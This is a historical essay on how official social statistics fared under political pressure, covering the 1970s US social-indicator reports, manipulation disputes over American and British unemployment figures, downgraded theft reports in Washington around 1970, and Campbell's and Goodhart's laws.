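The best evidence on whether senior federal officials used *Social Indicators, 1973* comes from a survey by Nathan Caplan and Eugenia Barton of the University of Michigan. Senior officials had earlier said that they would value data of this kind, but most respondents did not know that the book existed, and very few had used it.

The study covered only one volume and one group of readers, so it would have missed any use by congressional staff, journalists, teachers or more junior officials. It also relied on people's own accounts of what they had read. The officials' earlier enthusiasm is weak evidence too, since it is easy to agree that good social data would be valuable, and few senior officials would tell an interviewer that they preferred to work without information. An official could want social data and still have no use for this particular book.

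The officials' reasons had partly to do with the report's publisher, the Office of Management and Budget, which they did not trust to interpret the figures. Their distrust is understandable, because the office reviews every department's budget request, and a department head who read in its report that a problem was shrinking would wonder whether a cut was coming. Charles Schultze, who had once run the budget office, wrote that the president's budget was a document meant to persuade Congress, in which the difficulty of the choices could not be emphasised.

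The budget office published hundreds of pages of trends without interpretation, which gave busy officials little reason to open the book. If the office had interpreted the trends, officials would have read the book as an argument about their budgets. The government needed an interpreter whom the departments trusted and who did not control their money, but it had none. A government that reports on AI will have the same difficulty if the office that writes the report also promotes, buys or regulates the technology.

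Obscurity also played a part, and a better author might not have fixed that. If most intended readers never learned that the book existed, distrust of the publisher explains only why the rest ignored it. A yearly presidential report with hearings in Congress would at least have been hard to miss, which was the strongest part of Mondale's case.

### Why the series stopped

Denis Johnston, who oversaw the second and third volumes, later wrote that the federal effort to produce comprehensive reports ended after the third. One of the reasons he gave was "the inherent weakness of descriptive statistics in explaining social phenomena". Cobb and Rixford collect several more from other writers:

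- Economic worries in the 1970s pushed social issues aside.
- Politics became more conservative, and the public trusted government less.
- Policymakers found the indicators of limited use.
- Social scientists had no theory comparable to economic theory, no common unit like money with which to add things up, and no agreed way to decide which trends were good.
- Economists' models failed to prevent inflation and unemployment, which weakened faith in the example that the movement had tried to follow.

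Some funders were losing patience well before the political climate changed. In November 1971 Murray Aborn of the National Science Foundation told a conference of indicator researchers that progress had been slower than the foundation expected. He warned that unless it sped up, their work could lose its separate place in the budget and have to compete with all other social science. At about the same time, Sheldon was asking for many years of patient research, though the funders had apparently expected results in about five.

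Most of these reasons are plausible, but several applied just as much in Europe. British, Dutch and German social scientists also lacked a common unit and had no better theory of society than the Americans, and their countries went through the same inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. Those problems made social reports less useful everywhere, but they cannot explain why the American ones ended and the European ones continued. The conservative turn is a better explanation, although Britain elected Margaret Thatcher in 1979, a year before Americans elected Ronald Reagan, and her government cut official statistics without ending *Social Trends*.

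Much of the underlying measurement continued. Agencies kept publishing *Health, United States* and *The Condition of Education*, and maintained data series that the movement had helped to start, including the American Housing Survey and a national survey of crime victims. Each of these had an agency that needed it for its own work and could ask Congress for the money, but no agency needed a report on society as a whole, and no official's job depended on producing one. This fits Biderman's 1966 finding that governments mostly count what they need to run their programs.

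The general table has also come back in a modest form. *U.S. Social Indicators*, a later federal compilation, gives 97 measures of "the state of the Nation" in six domains, from the economy to the environment. Statistical experts from across the government helped choose them, and the compilers included only areas where the federal government has significant responsibilities. So the table describes conditions, but like the statistics of the 1960s, it is tied to what agencies do.

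### Why the European reports lasted longer

Britain's Central Statistical Office started *Social Trends*, and its successor from 1996, the Office for National Statistics, continued it. The report ran for about forty years. In 1973 the Netherlands set up a separate government institute, the Social and Cultural Planning Office, which published a *Social and Cultural Report* every two years. In Germany, academic researchers did much of the early work, and from the 1980s the federal statistical office worked with them on a general report, the *Datenreport*.

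Heinz-Herbert Noll and the German sociologist Wolfgang Zapf, whom Cobb and Rixford quote, listed four conditions that made this possible in these countries: an explicit welfare-state program, governments that expected to intervene in society, innovative statistical agencies, and "geographical centrality".

The first two conditions seem the most important. A government that has promised housing, pensions and health care to everyone has an ongoing reason to publish figures on them, and so do its opponents. In Germany, demand also came from outside the statistical office. In *Social Reporting in the 1970s and in the 1990s*, Zapf recalls the first government report on the situation of the family, in 1968, and a trade union congress on the quality of life, in 1972. Germans were still commemorating both some 25 to 30 years later. American unions and churches did not take up the Mondale bill in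 a comparable way.

Geographical centrality is less convincing. If it means that the officials and researchers worked close together, West Germany fits badly, because its government was in Bonn, its statistical office in Wiesbaden and many of the researchers elsewhere. West Germany was also a federation, like the United States. Centrality may have helped in London or The Hague, but a country could evidently manage without it.

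The choice of publisher probably mattered too. The British and Dutch reports came from bodies that mainly did statistics or social research and did not set departments' budgets. The American series began in the budget office and then moved to the Commerce Department, where no law required it and it had no particular constituency. These few countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that a more suitable publisher would have saved the American series, but it does fit with what officials told Caplan and Barton.

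A report's survival for decades also doesn't prove that anyone used it, because a statistical office can keep publishing a book that ministers never read, particularly when it is cheap to produce and offends nobody. Finding out whether *Social Trends* influenced British policy more than its American counterpart influenced American policy would require a survey of British officials like the one Caplan and Barton carried out.

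### Did the movement fail?

The answer depends a good deal on what one thinks the movement was for. Judith Innes, an American planning scholar, argued in 1990 that indicators have influence only when they are relevant to their intended audience. She thought much of the benefit comes from developing them. People who work out together how to measure a problem may come to share an understanding of it, which limits the solutions they later consider.

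This partly explains the reception of *Social Indicators, 1973*. Statisticians compiled the book and sent it out, and most of the officials who were supposed to use it had no part in deciding what it contained. By Innes's standard, the volumes failed for a reason that more or better data would not have fixed. Cobb and Rixford are less sure than Innes that working on indicators together creates a shared understanding. They accept that it can, but argue that this does not happen automatically and that people are more likely to see a problem in a new way if they analyse its causes.

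Innes's argument has a practical difficulty. People who help design an indicator that will be used to judge them will understand it better, but they may also make sure that it does not embarrass them. Califano's welfare figures were useful partly because they contradicted what many people in Washington wanted to believe.

In 2017, Kenneth Land and Alex Michalos gave a more favourable assessment of the movement, based largely on the research that grew out of it. This included long-running surveys, the study of how people rate their own lives, and summary indices such as Land's index of child well-being. That work has clearly flourished, but both men helped to build the field they were assessing. Michalos founded its main journal, *Social Indicators Research*, in 1974, and the early American social indicators volumes drew on work by researchers like Land.

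Mondale wanted a report that a president would have to sign and defend, and that would change what officials decided about welfare, job training and the cities. Researchers could have a thriving journal and excellent surveys without any of that happening, so Land and Michalos's evidence does not show whether he got what he wanted. They also offer no evidence against Caplan and Barton's findings on whether the federal volumes reached the people who made decisions.

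## Unemployment figures under political pressure

Few senior officials read *Social Indicators, 1973*, but every president and prime minister follows the unemployment figures. Senator William Proxmire, who chaired Congress's Joint Economic Committee in the early 1970s, later called them "political dynamite". The Nixon administration targeted the people who explained the figures rather than changing the figures themselves. British governments in the 1980s repeatedly changed the rules for who was counted as unemployed, and could give a respectable reason for each change.

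### Counting the jobless without a definition

In 1930, as the Depression began, the US census tried to count the unemployed. According to the Missouri Secretary of State's *Unemployment Schedules*, census takers used a special form to list people over ten who had not been at a paying job the day before. They sorted these people into seven classes, from those truly out of work to those on paid vacation.

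Nobody had settled whether "unemployed" included a striker, a woman who sometimes helped in the family shop, or a man who had lost his job, found nothing and called himself retired. Officials hoped to agree on a definition later and then add up the census classes that fitted it. As Cobb and Rixford explain, some classes turned out to contain both people with jobs and people without them, so no combination of classes gave the number of unemployed. The census therefore could not provide the intended baseline for judging whether unemployment was falling. Bregger (1984), in *The Current Population Survey*, writes that nobody knew how many Americans were unemployed during the worst years of the Depression. A later estimate put the peak at about 25 percent.

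Earlier censuses had asked whether a person had an occupation, so a machinist who had been out of work for a year was still counted as a machinist. In the late 1930s statisticians began asking what the person had done in a particular period, eventually a specific week. The government tried this in a postcard census in 1937 and then in a monthly household survey, which began in 1940 and is now called the Current Population Survey. The survey puts each adult into one of three groups: employed, unemployed or not in the labour force. Unemployed people have no job, are available for one and are looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the first two groups who are unemployed.

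Until 1967 the survey also counted people as unemployed if they had not looked for work but told the interviewer they thought there was none to find. Interviewers did not ask about this, so the total depended partly on who happened to mention it. President Kennedy appointed a committee of experts under the economist Robert Gordon to review the figures, and said he wanted the public to have the highest confidence in them. The Gordon Committee, which published its report in 1962, wanted the survey to rely as little as possible on attitudes and volunteered remarks. Under its rule, jobless people would count as unemployed only if they could take a job now and had done something specific to find one in the past four weeks.

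The rule removed "discouraged workers", people who had given up looking for work, from the unemployment total. This exclusion is open to dispute, since they may be worse off than many of the people still counted. But the committee also asked for more information about people outside the labour force, and from 1967 the government collected regular figures on discouraged workers, so anyone who disagreed with the rule could add them back.

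The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau tested the new questions on a separate sample of households from 1964 to 1966 before using them in the official survey. Small changes in wording can change the result. In a 1982 test, for example, they learned that some people understood "on layoff" to mean any lost job, whereas the survey meant a job to which the worker expected to return. The need for testing also delayed improvements to the definition. In 1979 a second commission proposed a stricter definition of discouraged workers, and labor secretaries from both parties accepted it, but by 1984 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had still not adopted it because it had no money for the test.

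### The White House and the statisticians, 1971

For about twenty years, career staff at the Labor Department's Bureau of Labor Statistics had explained their figures to reporters at press briefings. *Politics and Federal Statistics*, a 2000 lecture by Janet Norwood, who worked at the bureau at the time and later ran it, describes how the briefings ended. In February 1971 the bureau reported that unemployment had fallen from 6.2 to 6.0 percent. Harold Goldstein, the career official in charge of the employment figures, called the fall "marginally significant". The rate had been rising for months, and a drop of 0.2 points was barely large enough to distinguish from sampling error. At almost the same time, the Secretary of Labor, James Hodgson, issued a statement calling the fall very significant. A month later Hodgson called another fall "heartening", while the bureau pointed out that employment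 and working hours had fallen too.

On 19 March Hodgson ended the briefings, saying he wanted to spare professional staff the awkwardness of questions about policy. This reason was at least partly genuine. According to *Four Commissioners*, a chapter in the bureau's official history, Commissioner Geoffrey Moore and two other senior economists had wanted to stop the briefings in 1969 on similar grounds. Press officers at the White House and the Labor Department had talked them out of it because stopping them would look political.

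But White House memos from 1971 show that the president's staff had another motive. On 10 March Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told an aide, Fred Malek, that it was time to "completely rearrange" the bureau, and asked for a study of whether its key people were compatible with the administration. Malek's plan included gathering "political background" on the bureau's staff.

The dispute got worse in July. The bureau reported a large fall in unemployment for June and warned that a problem with its seasonal adjustment might have exaggerated it. Nixon was furious, and on the tapes that Norwood later listened to in the National Archives, he demanded that Goldstein take a lie detector test. He also asked why the bureau had never mentioned statistical quirks when the rate was going up. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition notes that Goldstein had done so the previous autumn, when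 he told reporters that a rise in the rate was partly overstated. The warning about the June figures was also correct. When the bureau recalculated them with better seasonal factors, the fall was only half as large.

Later that month Malek reported that his staff had checked the politics of 35 people on the bureau's organisation chart and found 25 Democrats and one Republican. He also said that 13 of the 35 met "the other demographic criterion" that he and Haldeman had discussed. A memo three days later called these people "ethnics". The economist Dean Baker, in *The Proud Republican History of Paranoia and Anti-Semitism About Government Statistics*, describes the exercise more plainly as an order to identify Jews.

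Malek could not fire Goldstein, a career civil servant, but he could have him transferred. On a tape of 3 July, also in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, the budget director, George Shultz, had proposed reorganising the bureau so that Goldstein would be separated from the employment figures. That autumn Moore announced a reorganisation that split Goldstein's office in two and brought in a new deputy commissioner from outside. Moore said he was improving the bureau's management, and the budget office had indeed just told agencies to reorganise their statistical work. But in October Malek and another aide, Charles Colson, told Nixon that they had made "considerable progress" in reforming the bureau and now needed to replace Moore with someone "tough" and "loyal".

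Proxmire quickly had the Joint Economic Committee hold a hearing on the day each month's unemployment figures came out, so that the bureau's staff could explain them in public after all. The hearings continued into the 1980s. Investigators for a House subcommittee interviewed 65 people and found no evidence of a conspiracy to politicise the statistics, but the memos and tapes that would have shown one were inside the White House. Outsiders often cannot prove why an official moved a statistician to another job, so a safeguard that depends on proving bad motives is weak.

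Over the next few years the budget office adopted rules that applied regardless of motive. Agencies had to publish their release dates in advance and issue the figures in writing, and political officials had to wait an hour before commenting. From 1974 only the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers could see the numbers early, to brief the president. Nixon's own officials had promoted the one-hour delay since 1969. Axios' *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022) found the delay still in force, though one former White House economist thought it could be shorter now that news travels faster.

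### Britain's count of people on benefit

Britain's official monthly unemployment figure was a by-product of running the unemployment offices rather than the result of a survey. Biderman had described this kind of administrative statistic in 1966. Until 1982 officials counted people registered for work at government jobcentres, and after that they counted people claiming benefits because they were unemployed. A change in the benefit rules could therefore change the total even if nobody found or lost a job.

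Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, contains the government's own list of changes since 1979 that had noticeably affected the adult unemployment figures, along with one that was about to take effect.

| Date | Change | Estimated effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Claimants attend benefit offices every two weeks | +20,000 |
| November 1981 | Higher long-term benefit for some men over 60 | −37,000 over a year |
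| October 1982 | Count claimants instead of people registered at jobcentres | −190,000 |
| April–August 1983 | Many men aged 60 and over no longer have to attend a benefit office | −162,000 |
| July 1985 | Correction of records in Northern Ireland | about −5,000 |
| March 1986 | Compile the figures two weeks later | −55,000 |

These add up to a net reduction of about 430,000, or 13 percent of the official total at the end of 1985. The sum is rough because officials made the estimates in different years.

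Ministers and critics disagreed about the number of changes to the unemployment measure because they counted different kinds of change. In Hansard (1988), a minister said that the government had changed the method only twice since 1979, in 1982 and 1986. He left out the 1983 change, presumably because it altered who had to attend a benefit office and not how officials counted those who did. In Hansard (1996), Tim Holt, who ran the Office for National Statistics (ONS), counted nine changes large enough for statisticians to recalculate earlier years. According to The Independent, the Unemployment Unit, a union-funded research body, had found more than 30.

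The critics' table published by Radical Statistics has 20 entries up to June 1988. They include tighter tests of whether people were available for work, training schemes that took people off the register, and a 1986 change that enlarged the base for the unemployment rate, cutting the rate by an estimated 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Sixteen entries lowered the count or the rate, one raised it, and three have no estimate. Nine is probably the best count of substantial changes to the official total, but the critics' lists better show how often the government changed who was likely to be in it.

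The government had reasons for its changes. It made registration at jobcentres voluntary in 1982 to save money and to spare unemployed people from visiting two offices, and this would have made the old count incomplete. Some 78,000 of the 190,000 people removed from the count that year came off because records were computerised and more accurate. The delay in 1986 removed people who were no longer unemployed when officials counted them. Officials announced the main changes and published details of their effects.

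They also published a "consistent series" that recalculated earlier years to match the current coverage. In Hansard (1986) this series shows unemployment rising from 1.16 million in June 1979 to 3.18 million in December 1985, so the government was not hiding the trend. But each recalculation also lowered the earlier figures. In Hansard (1995) a minister gave the June 1979 figure as only 1.07 million, apparently because later changes had removed more people from the count. The series gave a reasonable idea of the change between two years, but its figure for how many people were out of work depended on the current benefit rules.

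Opposition MPs kept asking what the total would be under the 1979 rules. Holt refused to estimate it because he would have had to guess how people would have behaved under those rules. This is a fair point, since someone who loses a benefit may take a job sooner. But his refusal left campaigners as the only source of estimates. In its last comparison, the Unemployment Unit put the claimant count about a million below what the old jobcentre count would have shown.

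This does not prove that ministers set out to lower the figure. A government that wants to spend less on benefits will tighten the rules anyway, which lowers the unemployment count. But ministers had little reason to correct a measure that fell whenever they cut benefits. Gregg (1994), in *Out for the Count*, thought the argument over political manipulation had missed the wider problem that frequent changes had left researchers with little data suitable for studying unemployment.

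### One town, two rates

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 600 of them have jobs, and nobody is waiting to start one. The survey definition of unemployment that Holt described in Hansard (1999) comes from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. It counts people as unemployed if they have no paid job, can start one within two weeks, and either have looked for work in the past four weeks or are waiting to start a job.

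| Group | People | In the claims count? | Unemployed in the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In paid work | 600 | No | No |
| Claiming benefit, available and looking | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Claiming benefit but not looking | 10 | Yes | No |
| Available and looking, but not claiming | 20 | No | Yes |
| Not working, looking or claiming | 350 | No | No |

The claims count includes 30 unemployed people, which gives a rate of 4.8 percent (30 out of 630). The survey counts 40, which gives a rate of 6.3 percent (40 out of 640). The third group might include a 61-year-old man who still collects benefits but has stopped looking for work, and the fourth might include a woman who cannot claim benefits because her husband earns too much.

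Now suppose that the government lets the ten claimants who are not looking for work keep their benefits without signing on, roughly as it did with older men in 1983. The claims rate falls to 20 divided by 620, or 3.2 percent. The survey rate stays at 6.3 percent, because nobody has found a job or changed whether they are looking for one.

The rate also depends on which workers officials count in its base. If 50 of the 600 workers are self-employed and officials leave them out, the base is the other 550 plus the 30 claimants, and the original claims rate is 30 divided by 580, or 5.2 percent. Including the self-employed lowers it to 4.8 percent.

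### How the survey became Britain's headline figure

Britain's Labour Force Survey had used the international definition of unemployment since 1984, but it ran only once a year until 1991 and then every quarter, so it could not give journalists a new number each month. In Hansard (1996), a minister defended having two official measures and said they showed broadly similar trends. That was a reasonable defence of the claimant count as a guide to whether unemployment was rising or falling, but it did not help people decide which measure of its level to believe.

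By the mid-1990s many people distrusted both the unemployment count and the government. Bill McLennan, then head of the government's Central Statistical Office, said officials published the figures correctly but the public thought otherwise. A Labour MP told the Commons that a review by the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, had found that the public did not trust the government's unemployment data (Hansard, 1995). The minister replied that he was considering the review's conclusions.

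The ONS chose a fairly cheap solution. The Independent's *Measurement of jobless total to be improved* reported that many experts preferred an option costing £8 million to £10 million a year, but that the ONS expected to get monthly figures from the existing quarterly surveys for about £250,000. Each month from April 1998, it published an average of the latest three months. By the end of that year, the ONS summary of the labour market gave the survey rate first, at 6.2 percent for August to October, and the claimant count second. The claimant rate in September was 4.6 percent, according to Labour Market Trends (1998).

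The new headline figure was 1.6 points higher than the old one. The Labour government had come to power only in 1997, after years of attacking the claimant count in opposition, and would have been embarrassed to keep relying on that count. A government that had spent a decade defending the lower figure would have found the change harder.

### Which protections worked

A stable definition protected the figures best when politicians could not change it as a side effect of other policies. The American and British surveys were based on people's answers about their own activity, so a new benefit rule or a new minister could not change who counted as unemployed. The claimant count also had clear rules, but these were the rules for paying benefits, which the government revised whenever its policy changed.

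Release dates announced in advance make it harder for a government to hold back a bad number until after an election. Together with the one-hour rule, they give reporters time to read the statisticians' account before the politicians'. But they cannot stop a government from ending a publication. According to The New York Sun's *Why Is the Government Publishing Labor Statistics*, President Trump's choice to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics caused an uproar by suggesting that the government do without monthly employment reports, though the White House said it hoped to keep them.

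Goldstein kept his salary because of his career status, but he lost his post. Norwood concluded that Nixon's attempt to control the bureau "did not work". She was right that the staff kept reporting what they found, but Goldstein was no longer the spokesman for the unemployment figures, and the regular briefings did not return. Moore had a four-year term, but John Dean, the White House counsel, advised in 1971 that the president could remove him anyway. After winning the 1972 election, Nixon asked all his appointees for their resignations and accepted Moore's two months before his term ended. Moore's successor, Julius Shiskin, refused to offer his resignation when Gerald Ford became president, and kept the job. In 2025 Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, which suggests that a fixed term still protects a commissioner only as long as the president respects it.

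A second source of figures finally allowed Britain to stop relying on the disputed claimant count. Anyone who doubted the count could compare it with a survey that did not depend on benefit rules, and once the survey was frequent enough, the ONS could make it the main measure. But outsiders must be able to collect the second set of figures, which is much harder when a company holds the only data about itself.

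Britain still publishes the claimant count, which is timely and gives more local detail than a sample survey can. But the count still changes when the benefit rules change. London Datastore's *The impact of the roll-out of Universal Credit on the Claimant Count* explains that Universal Credit, introduced from 2013, requires more people to look for work and so widens the group counted.

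## Crime statistics and Campbell's law

Unlike the British officials who counted the unemployed, police commanders sometimes risk their jobs when their figures rise, and their own officers write the reports that crime figures come from. The best-documented early example of the problems this can cause comes from Washington, D.C., around 1970. The psychologist Donald Campbell used it as evidence for what is now called Campbell's law.

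### How a crime becomes a statistic

The FBI has collected crime figures from local police departments since 1930. In the 1960s newspapers and politicians mostly followed its Crime Index, the total number of offences in seven categories: murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, car theft and thefts of property worth $50 or more. Each offence counted equally, so a $50 theft added as much to the Index as a murder. The Index could include an employee's theft of $50 from a colleague's desk, but not the embezzlement of a million dollars from the company.

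*Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974) divides the production of a crime statistic into seven stages. Something happens that might be a crime, somebody notices, and somebody tells the police. The police decide whether it was a crime and what kind, a superior may review the decision, and the department then assigns the case to an FBI category and publishes the total. A change at any stage can change the total, even if the number of crimes stays the same.

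Albert Biderman wrote in 1967 that about a third of robberies and two-thirds of burglaries were never reported to the police. Victims report more crimes when they trust the police, so better policing can raise the reported crime rate. *Politics of Police Reporting in Indianapolis, 1948-1978* (1982) describes how that city's police shifted in the mid-1950s from vice and traffic enforcement to taking citizens' complaints. Reported crime rose dramatically, and the public blamed the police for failing to control it.

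Recorded theft can also rise when more households buy insurance, even if thieves take no more than before. Victims usually need a police report to claim for stolen property, and they have a reason to overstate its value.

Police officers had a good deal of discretion over whether to treat a complaint as a crime. Their decisions depended partly on what the complainant wanted, how respectfully he spoke to them, his social class, and how well he knew the offender. A purse-snatching counted as a robbery only if the thief used more force than he needed to get the purse.

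Changes in record-keeping could have even larger effects. Chicago's recorded thefts rose from about 10,000 to about 30,000 a year when a reforming police chief changed the bookkeeping. In Philadelphia, recorded major crimes rose by 70 percent between 1951 and 1953, after a new commissioner discovered that one district had handled 5,000 more complaints than it had recorded.

### Washington's $49 thefts

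During his 1968 campaign, Richard Nixon proposed making Washington "a national laboratory" for his policies on crime. States and cities handled most policing, but the federal government ran the capital. The city's police force grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 in September 1970. The city also installed brighter street lights, and its new drug treatment program grew from 10 patients to more than 2,300 in a year.

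The administration had promised success and badly needed the figures to show it. Campbell had warned in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that a political system committed in advance to its reforms "cannot tolerate learning of failure". Jerry Wilson, who became Washington's police chief in August 1969, reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime in their districts. The Index fell the next year.

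| | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | Change, 1969–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts of $50 or more | 7,876 | 11,508 | 9,414 | −18% |
| All other Index crimes | 41,484 | 50,721 | 49,897 | −2% |
| Crime Index | 49,360 | 62,229 | 59,311 | −5% |

Thefts of $50 or more made up less than a fifth of the Index in 1969 but accounted for 72 percent of its fall. They were also the easiest crimes to downgrade, since an officer only had to record a lower value. Patrick Collins, a reporter for the *Washington Daily News*, found several thefts that the police had valued at about $49 although insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more. The police answered that nobody can accurately value missing property, and that such errors had always happened.

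David Seidman and Michael Couzens thought the question was whether the errors had increased. They could not revalue years of stolen goods, so they compared the monthly numbers of thefts above and below $50. The two numbers should rise and fall together, because thieves' habits change slowly. Inflation should also push a growing share of thefts above $50, as it was in other large cities.

Washington followed this pattern until 1969. Between July 1967 and August 1969, each additional theft above $50 in a month was associated with about 1.24 additional thefts below $50, and the number of larger thefts accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the number of smaller ones. Between September 1969, just after Wilson took over, and June 1971, those figures were 0.31 and under 9 percent. Seidman and Couzens tested whether a single line could fit both periods about as well as two separate lines.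 The test statistic was 86, and about 5 would have been enough to reject the single line. This overstates the certainty, because the test assumes that each month's error is unrelated to the next month's, and here they were related.

The police offered another explanation. They said small thefts only appeared to increase because stations had recorded many tiny thefts in separate complaint books until Wilson abolished them in November 1969. Seidman and Couzens removed all thefts under $5 and found almost the same pattern.

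Their case on burglary is weaker. They inferred that officers were downgrading burglaries as well because recorded burglaries continued to move closely with the larger thefts. But burglaries and large thefts would also have fallen together if the new police officers and street lights had reduced crime. Their test was inconclusive for robbery.

Nobody found an order to falsify reports, and the *Washington Post* investigated and concluded that headquarters had not issued one. Wilson denied that his department had manipulated the figures, though he told reporters in 1972 that "if crime was not reduced I would probably be replaced". An officer who knew that his commander wanted a lower crime rate had a reason to falsify reports even without an order.

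After the newspaper stories, Wilson announced an outside audit as he left a meeting with Nixon. The auditors, Ernst & Ernst, examined 440 thefts from three budget years that police had valued at between $35 and $65. The share valued below $50 rose from 41 percent in the first year to 54 percent in the second and 64 percent in the third. The auditors re-estimated the values and found 74 errors, of which 64 made the theft look less serious and nine made it look more serious.

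The audit gives weaker evidence on whether undervaluing had increased. Undervaluing affected 12 percent of the sample in the first year, 8 percent in the second and 23 percent in the third, but police forms began to include the victim's own estimate that year, which made errors easier to find. The audit also began only a month before Wilson became chief, so there was no earlier period for comparison. The evidence supports Seidman and Couzens's conclusion that downgrading caused at least part of the fall, but nobody can say how large a part.

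They also looked, more casually, at 29 other cities. Baltimore and five others showed a similar pattern at some point. Most did not, though the method could not detect a police force that had been undervaluing thefts all along.

In January 1973 the FBI began to count all thefts in the Index, regardless of value, because inflation had made the $50 threshold meaningless. This removed the incentive for police to value thefts at $49, along with the method for detecting that practice. It also meant that the theft of a 15-cent candy bar counted as much as a murder in the Index. According to researchers cited by The Society Pages, New York police later also undervalued thefts, keeping them below the $1,000 felony threshold because the department's performance system did not count lesser thefts.

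### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell put forward his law in a mid-1970s paper on evaluating government programs. The more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...".

Some police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, and that those who confessed to the most were punished less. These confessions raised the clearance rate, but Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to some crimes they had not committed.

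Campbell's clearest example came from schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas. Contractors used teaching machines to teach children who were behind in school, and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers taught normally, but not once the score had become the goal. AI developers face a version of this problem when test questions get into a model's training data.

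Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also made a stronger claim about the Washington case than the people who had studied it, writing that corrupted crime figures were the main effect of Nixon's crackdown. He collected cases where an indicator had gone wrong, which cannot show how often that happens. Researchers would have to compare many indicators under different amounts of pressure to test his claim that the more an indicator is used for decisions, the more prone it is to corruption.

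People often confuse Campbell's law with one that the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, proposed in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. British officials had seen a fairly stable relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money in the economy, and hoped to use it to control the money supply. In the early 1970s the relationship broke down. Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.

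Goodhart's law can apply even when everyone reports accurately. Banks can count their deposits honestly, but if they and their customers change how they borrow and save, the old relationship between money and interest rates will still fail. In Washington, by contrast, the police changed how they recorded the thefts. An audit can catch an officer who falsely valued a stolen camera at $49, but it cannot restore a relationship that failed because people changed their behavior.

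### Asking the victims

In the mid-1960s, Biderman and others had tried counting crime by asking people directly. In 1972 the federal government began a national survey of crime victims, now called the National Crime Victimization Survey. Census Bureau interviewers question everyone aged 12 or over in a random sample of households about the previous six months, and return every six months for three and a half years. They describe kinds of events in everyday language, and ask whether the victim told the police and, if not, why. Survey staff then classify each event, so the police have no part in the result.

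Because the interviewers ask about calls to the police, the survey can also estimate how much crime goes unreported. In 2023, according to PolitiFact, victims reported 44.7 percent of violent crimes to the police, and 38 percent of those in urban areas.

The survey and the police figures have sometimes differed greatly. The FBI's rate of violent crime rose by more than 80 percent between 1973 and 1991, but the survey's rate was almost the same in both years. The most likely explanation is that more victims called the police and that police recorded more of the calls, especially those about violence in the home. Better recording raised the official figure in this case, unlike the pressure in Washington, which had lowered it.

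Britain has run its own survey since the early 1980s. According to the New Statesman, the survey for years estimated more than three times as many crimes as the police recorded, but after a change in recording in the late 1990s it estimated about twice as many.

Two counts of the same crime can differ without either being wrong. In 2025 Washington's police counted 126 homicides in the city, and the FBI's system counted 116. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) accepts both as correct under their own rules. The two systems differ in their definitions, in which agencies report to them, and in whether they use the date of the crime or of the report. The victim survey, by design, leaves out murder victims, who cannot be interviewed, as well as young children, businesses, prisoners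 and homeless people.

A victim survey also depends on memory and candour. Before the national survey began, interviewers in San Jose, California, visited people whom police files listed as victims, without telling them why they had been chosen. About three-quarters mentioned the crime. Among assault victims, only about half did, and among those assaulted by a relative, about a fifth. Some may have forgotten, and others may not have wanted to talk about it, perhaps because the attacker was in the next room.

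People also remember old crimes as more recent than they were. For many years the survey therefore used the first interview only as a reference point, so that interviewers could recognise events they had already heard about. The wording of the questions also matters. When the government redesigned them in the early 1990s, the estimate of violent crime rose by about half.

### Are two flawed measures better than one?

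Suppose a city has 1,000 robberies in each of two years, and victims report 600 of them to the police each year. The police record 540 in the first year and 450 in the second, when an election is coming, and the mayor announces that robbery has fallen by 17 percent. A victim survey in which one victim in five forgets the robbery would estimate 800 each year, which is too low but correctly shows no change. Since victims reported just as many robberies in the second year, the drop must have come from the police recording fewer of the reports.

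Checking police records against victim surveys works because pressure on the police, which distorts the records, is unrelated to victims' forgetfulness, which distorts the surveys. It fails when the same thing affects both measures. If people begin to see a husband who hits his wife as a criminal, more women will report the violence to both the police and survey interviewers. Both measures will then rise even if violence in the home has not, and their agreement will make the false increase more convincing.

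The survey must also be large enough to detect the change. If 1 percent of people are robbed in a year, a sample of 5,000 contains about 50 victims, and chance can move that number by about 14 in either direction. A 17 percent fall would mean only eight or nine fewer victims, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. A national survey can follow national trends, but a survey of ordinary size could not have settled the argument about Washington in 1971.

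When two measures disagree, a third often helps show which one is wrong. The American murder rate was 9.4 per 100,000 people in 1973 and 9.8 in 1991, which fits the flat line in the survey much better than the 80 percent rise in the FBI's figures. Criminologists have also used murder to check the figures of individual cities. Police Magazine reports that Rick Rosenfeld, a former president of the American Society of Criminology, questioned New Orleans's figures because the city reported among the fewest aggravated assaults in the country but a great many homicides.

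A second measure of crime can be used to check the first if the two go wrong for different reasons and the second is precise enough for the question. Comparing them is better for exposing a false trend than for finding the true level of crime, which nobody knows.

### Numbers that held up

Washington had a similar dispute more than fifty years later. In August 2025 President Trump took temporary control of the city's police, alleging that officials had faked a fall in crime. In *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, one commander describes a shooting in which nobody was hit. He reported it as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which is included in the public daily count, but a superior told him it was "endangerment with a firearm", which is left out.

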